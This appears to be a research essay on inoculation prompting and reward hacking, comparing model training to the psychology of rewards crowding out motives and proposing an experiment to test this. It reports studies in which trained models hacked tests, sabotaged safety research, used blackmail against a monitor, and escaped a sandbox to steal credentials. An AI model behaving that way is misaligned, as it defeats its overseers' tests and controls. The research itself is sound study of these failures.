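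Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found the same in four other settings (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). In one, they trained Gemma 2B on arithmetic conversations in which the user was always right, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Most prompts stating that the user was correct reduced this habit, while unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" did not work well. Small changes in wording mattered, though, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

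*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula. Suppose the training signal favors a behavior with probability q, and the original model shows it with probability π₀ under the training prompt. The signal then acts like a reward of

β × log(q / π₀),

plus a constant that doesn't affect the result. If the data always shows a model cheating on tests (q = 1) and the original model cheats 2% of the time, this reward is 3.9β. If an instruction to cheat raises the original rate to 50%, only 0.7β remains, because the instruction already accounts for most of the behavior.

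This fits another result from Wichers and colleagues. In four of five cases, prompts that drew out more of the bad behavior before training also tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no prompt drew out any cheating, so the correlation couldn't be calculated.

### When cheating earns the reward

Those experiments taught models by example. Reinforcement learning is closer to paying people, because the model is rewarded for what it does. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by making a program exit before the tests run. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt presented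 reward hacking as acceptable, models still learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) made the first attempt to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models reliably learned to hack but only sometimes became misaligned. The researchers compared six training prompts on the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, and the model learned to hack under all six. On two of the tests, misalignment was highest under inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. But the researchers trained only one model per prompt, so chance could explain the difference.

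In a study with more runs, Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so correct programs would fail and cheating was rewarded. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Five models that learned to hack without an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that learned to hack with one scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

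The reward was the same with and without the prompt, so the result is good evidence that the reason given for rewarded behavior can change how that behavior generalizes, at least in this model and set of problems.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the reason in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model defended reward hacking in debates and judged its own hacks more favorably. Yet once it had learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs. The documents alone had raised one of the ten measures, but the difference remained when they left that measure out.

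Similar documents did work when they taught a new association. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to hack. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. The researchers suspect that the first set of documents failed because the model already associated hacking with bad behavior, and a modest amount of training could not undo that association.

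In people, crowding out depends on what they conclude about their own behavior. But the model's stated opinion of hacking did not predict how hacking changed it. If a model said after training that it cooperated only for the reward, that would be equally weak evidence that its cooperation depended on the reward.

### Behavior that depends on the situation

Inoculation doesn't erase the unwanted behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, still gave misaligned answers under some harmless-looking system prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts placed the model in an environment described by an invented word. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 under the usual test prompt but 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine. Even negating the original instruction often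 brought the behavior back.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that revived a behavior most strongly also produced internal activity most like that produced by the original training prompt. This internal similarity predicted the revival better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the internal similarity causes the behavior to return.

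A person who has lost interest in puzzles has presumably lost it in every setting, but an inoculated model may have learned to act differently in different situations. If a model cooperated less under one prompt, that would therefore be weak evidence that its motive had faded, because it might cooperate again under another prompt.

A larger experiment at Anthropic shows that bad behavior can depend closely on the chance of a reward. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks. But the trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy and no reward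 to gain by misbehaving.

When a reward crowds out a person's motive, the person behaves worse once the reward is gone, but this model behaved worst when a reward was within reach. It seems to have kept its earlier restraint when nothing was at stake, although the researchers warn that this kind of misalignment is very hard to spot with ordinary tests.

### How far the analogy goes

Inoculation resembles overjustification in one respect. In both, the behavior occurs while there is an outside reason for it, and once that reason is removed, less of the behavior remains than if the reason had never been there.

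People who lose interest in a puzzle after being rewarded for it liked it beforehand. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models to show traits the models did not have at first, so inoculation stopped them from acquiring a habit and did not damage an earlier motive.

Suppose a model cooperates 65% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 95% of the time when the prompt promises payment. If it then trains, with the promise in place, on examples that show cooperation 95% of the time, it has nothing to learn and still cooperates 65% of the time under the ordinary prompt. A copy trained on the same examples without the promise would rise to 95%. The promise cancels the benefit of the training but doesn't reduce the model's original cooperation.

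The model's cooperation could fall below 65% if the training examples were less cooperative than the model is with the promise. Training on examples that cooperate 80% of the time would cut its odds of cooperating with the promise from 19 to 1 (95%) to 4 to 1 (80%). If the same proportional cut applied under the ordinary prompt, cooperation would fall from 65% to 28%. A reward for cooperating would not cause this drop, because it never pushes cooperation down. So neither the formula nor the experiments give a reason to expect that rewarding a model for cooperating would make it less cooperative.

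### An experiment that could show crowding out

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether rewards can crowd out a machine learner's motives. A good test would start with a language model that, without being told to maximize points, cooperates in perhaps two thirds of anonymous, single-round games where defection pays more. The model should also share or help in other tasks even when doing so leaves it worse off, so that it has a motive that rewards could crowd out. The experimenter would then train several copies.

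| Copy | Reward during training | What the training prompt says about payment |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | None for cooperating | Nothing |
| Unannounced reward | For cooperating | Nothing |
| Announced reward | For cooperating | The model will be paid for cooperating |
| Control for wording | For cooperating | The model will be paid whatever it does |

All copies would play the same games for the same number of steps. The experimenter would then freeze the weights, remove the reward and any mention of payment, and measure cooperation again.

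If training simply makes cooperation more likely, every rewarded copy should cooperate more than the untreated one. If the announcement works like an inoculation prompt, the copy with the announced reward should cooperate about as much as the untreated copy, and the other two should cooperate more. Only crowding out predicts that the copy with the announced reward will cooperate less than the untreated copy. Research on people also supports comparing announced with unannounced rewards, because unexpected rewards do not seem to reduce people's interest.

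The training must not include rounds that reward the model for its own points without also rewarding cooperation. Those rounds would teach it to cooperate only when cooperation is rewarded. Its cooperation could then fall below the starting level because training had rewarded defection, which is the erosion by selfish training that Piche and colleagues found, rather than because of crowding out.

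The experimenter would also need several training runs per group and a range of test prompts, including some that resemble the training prompt. If the copy with the announced reward defected only in games that looked like the rewarded ones, it would probably have learned to treat those games as chances to earn a reward. If it also became less willing to share or help in tasks where nobody had ever mentioned a reward, that would be much stronger evidence that the reward had weakened a general motive.
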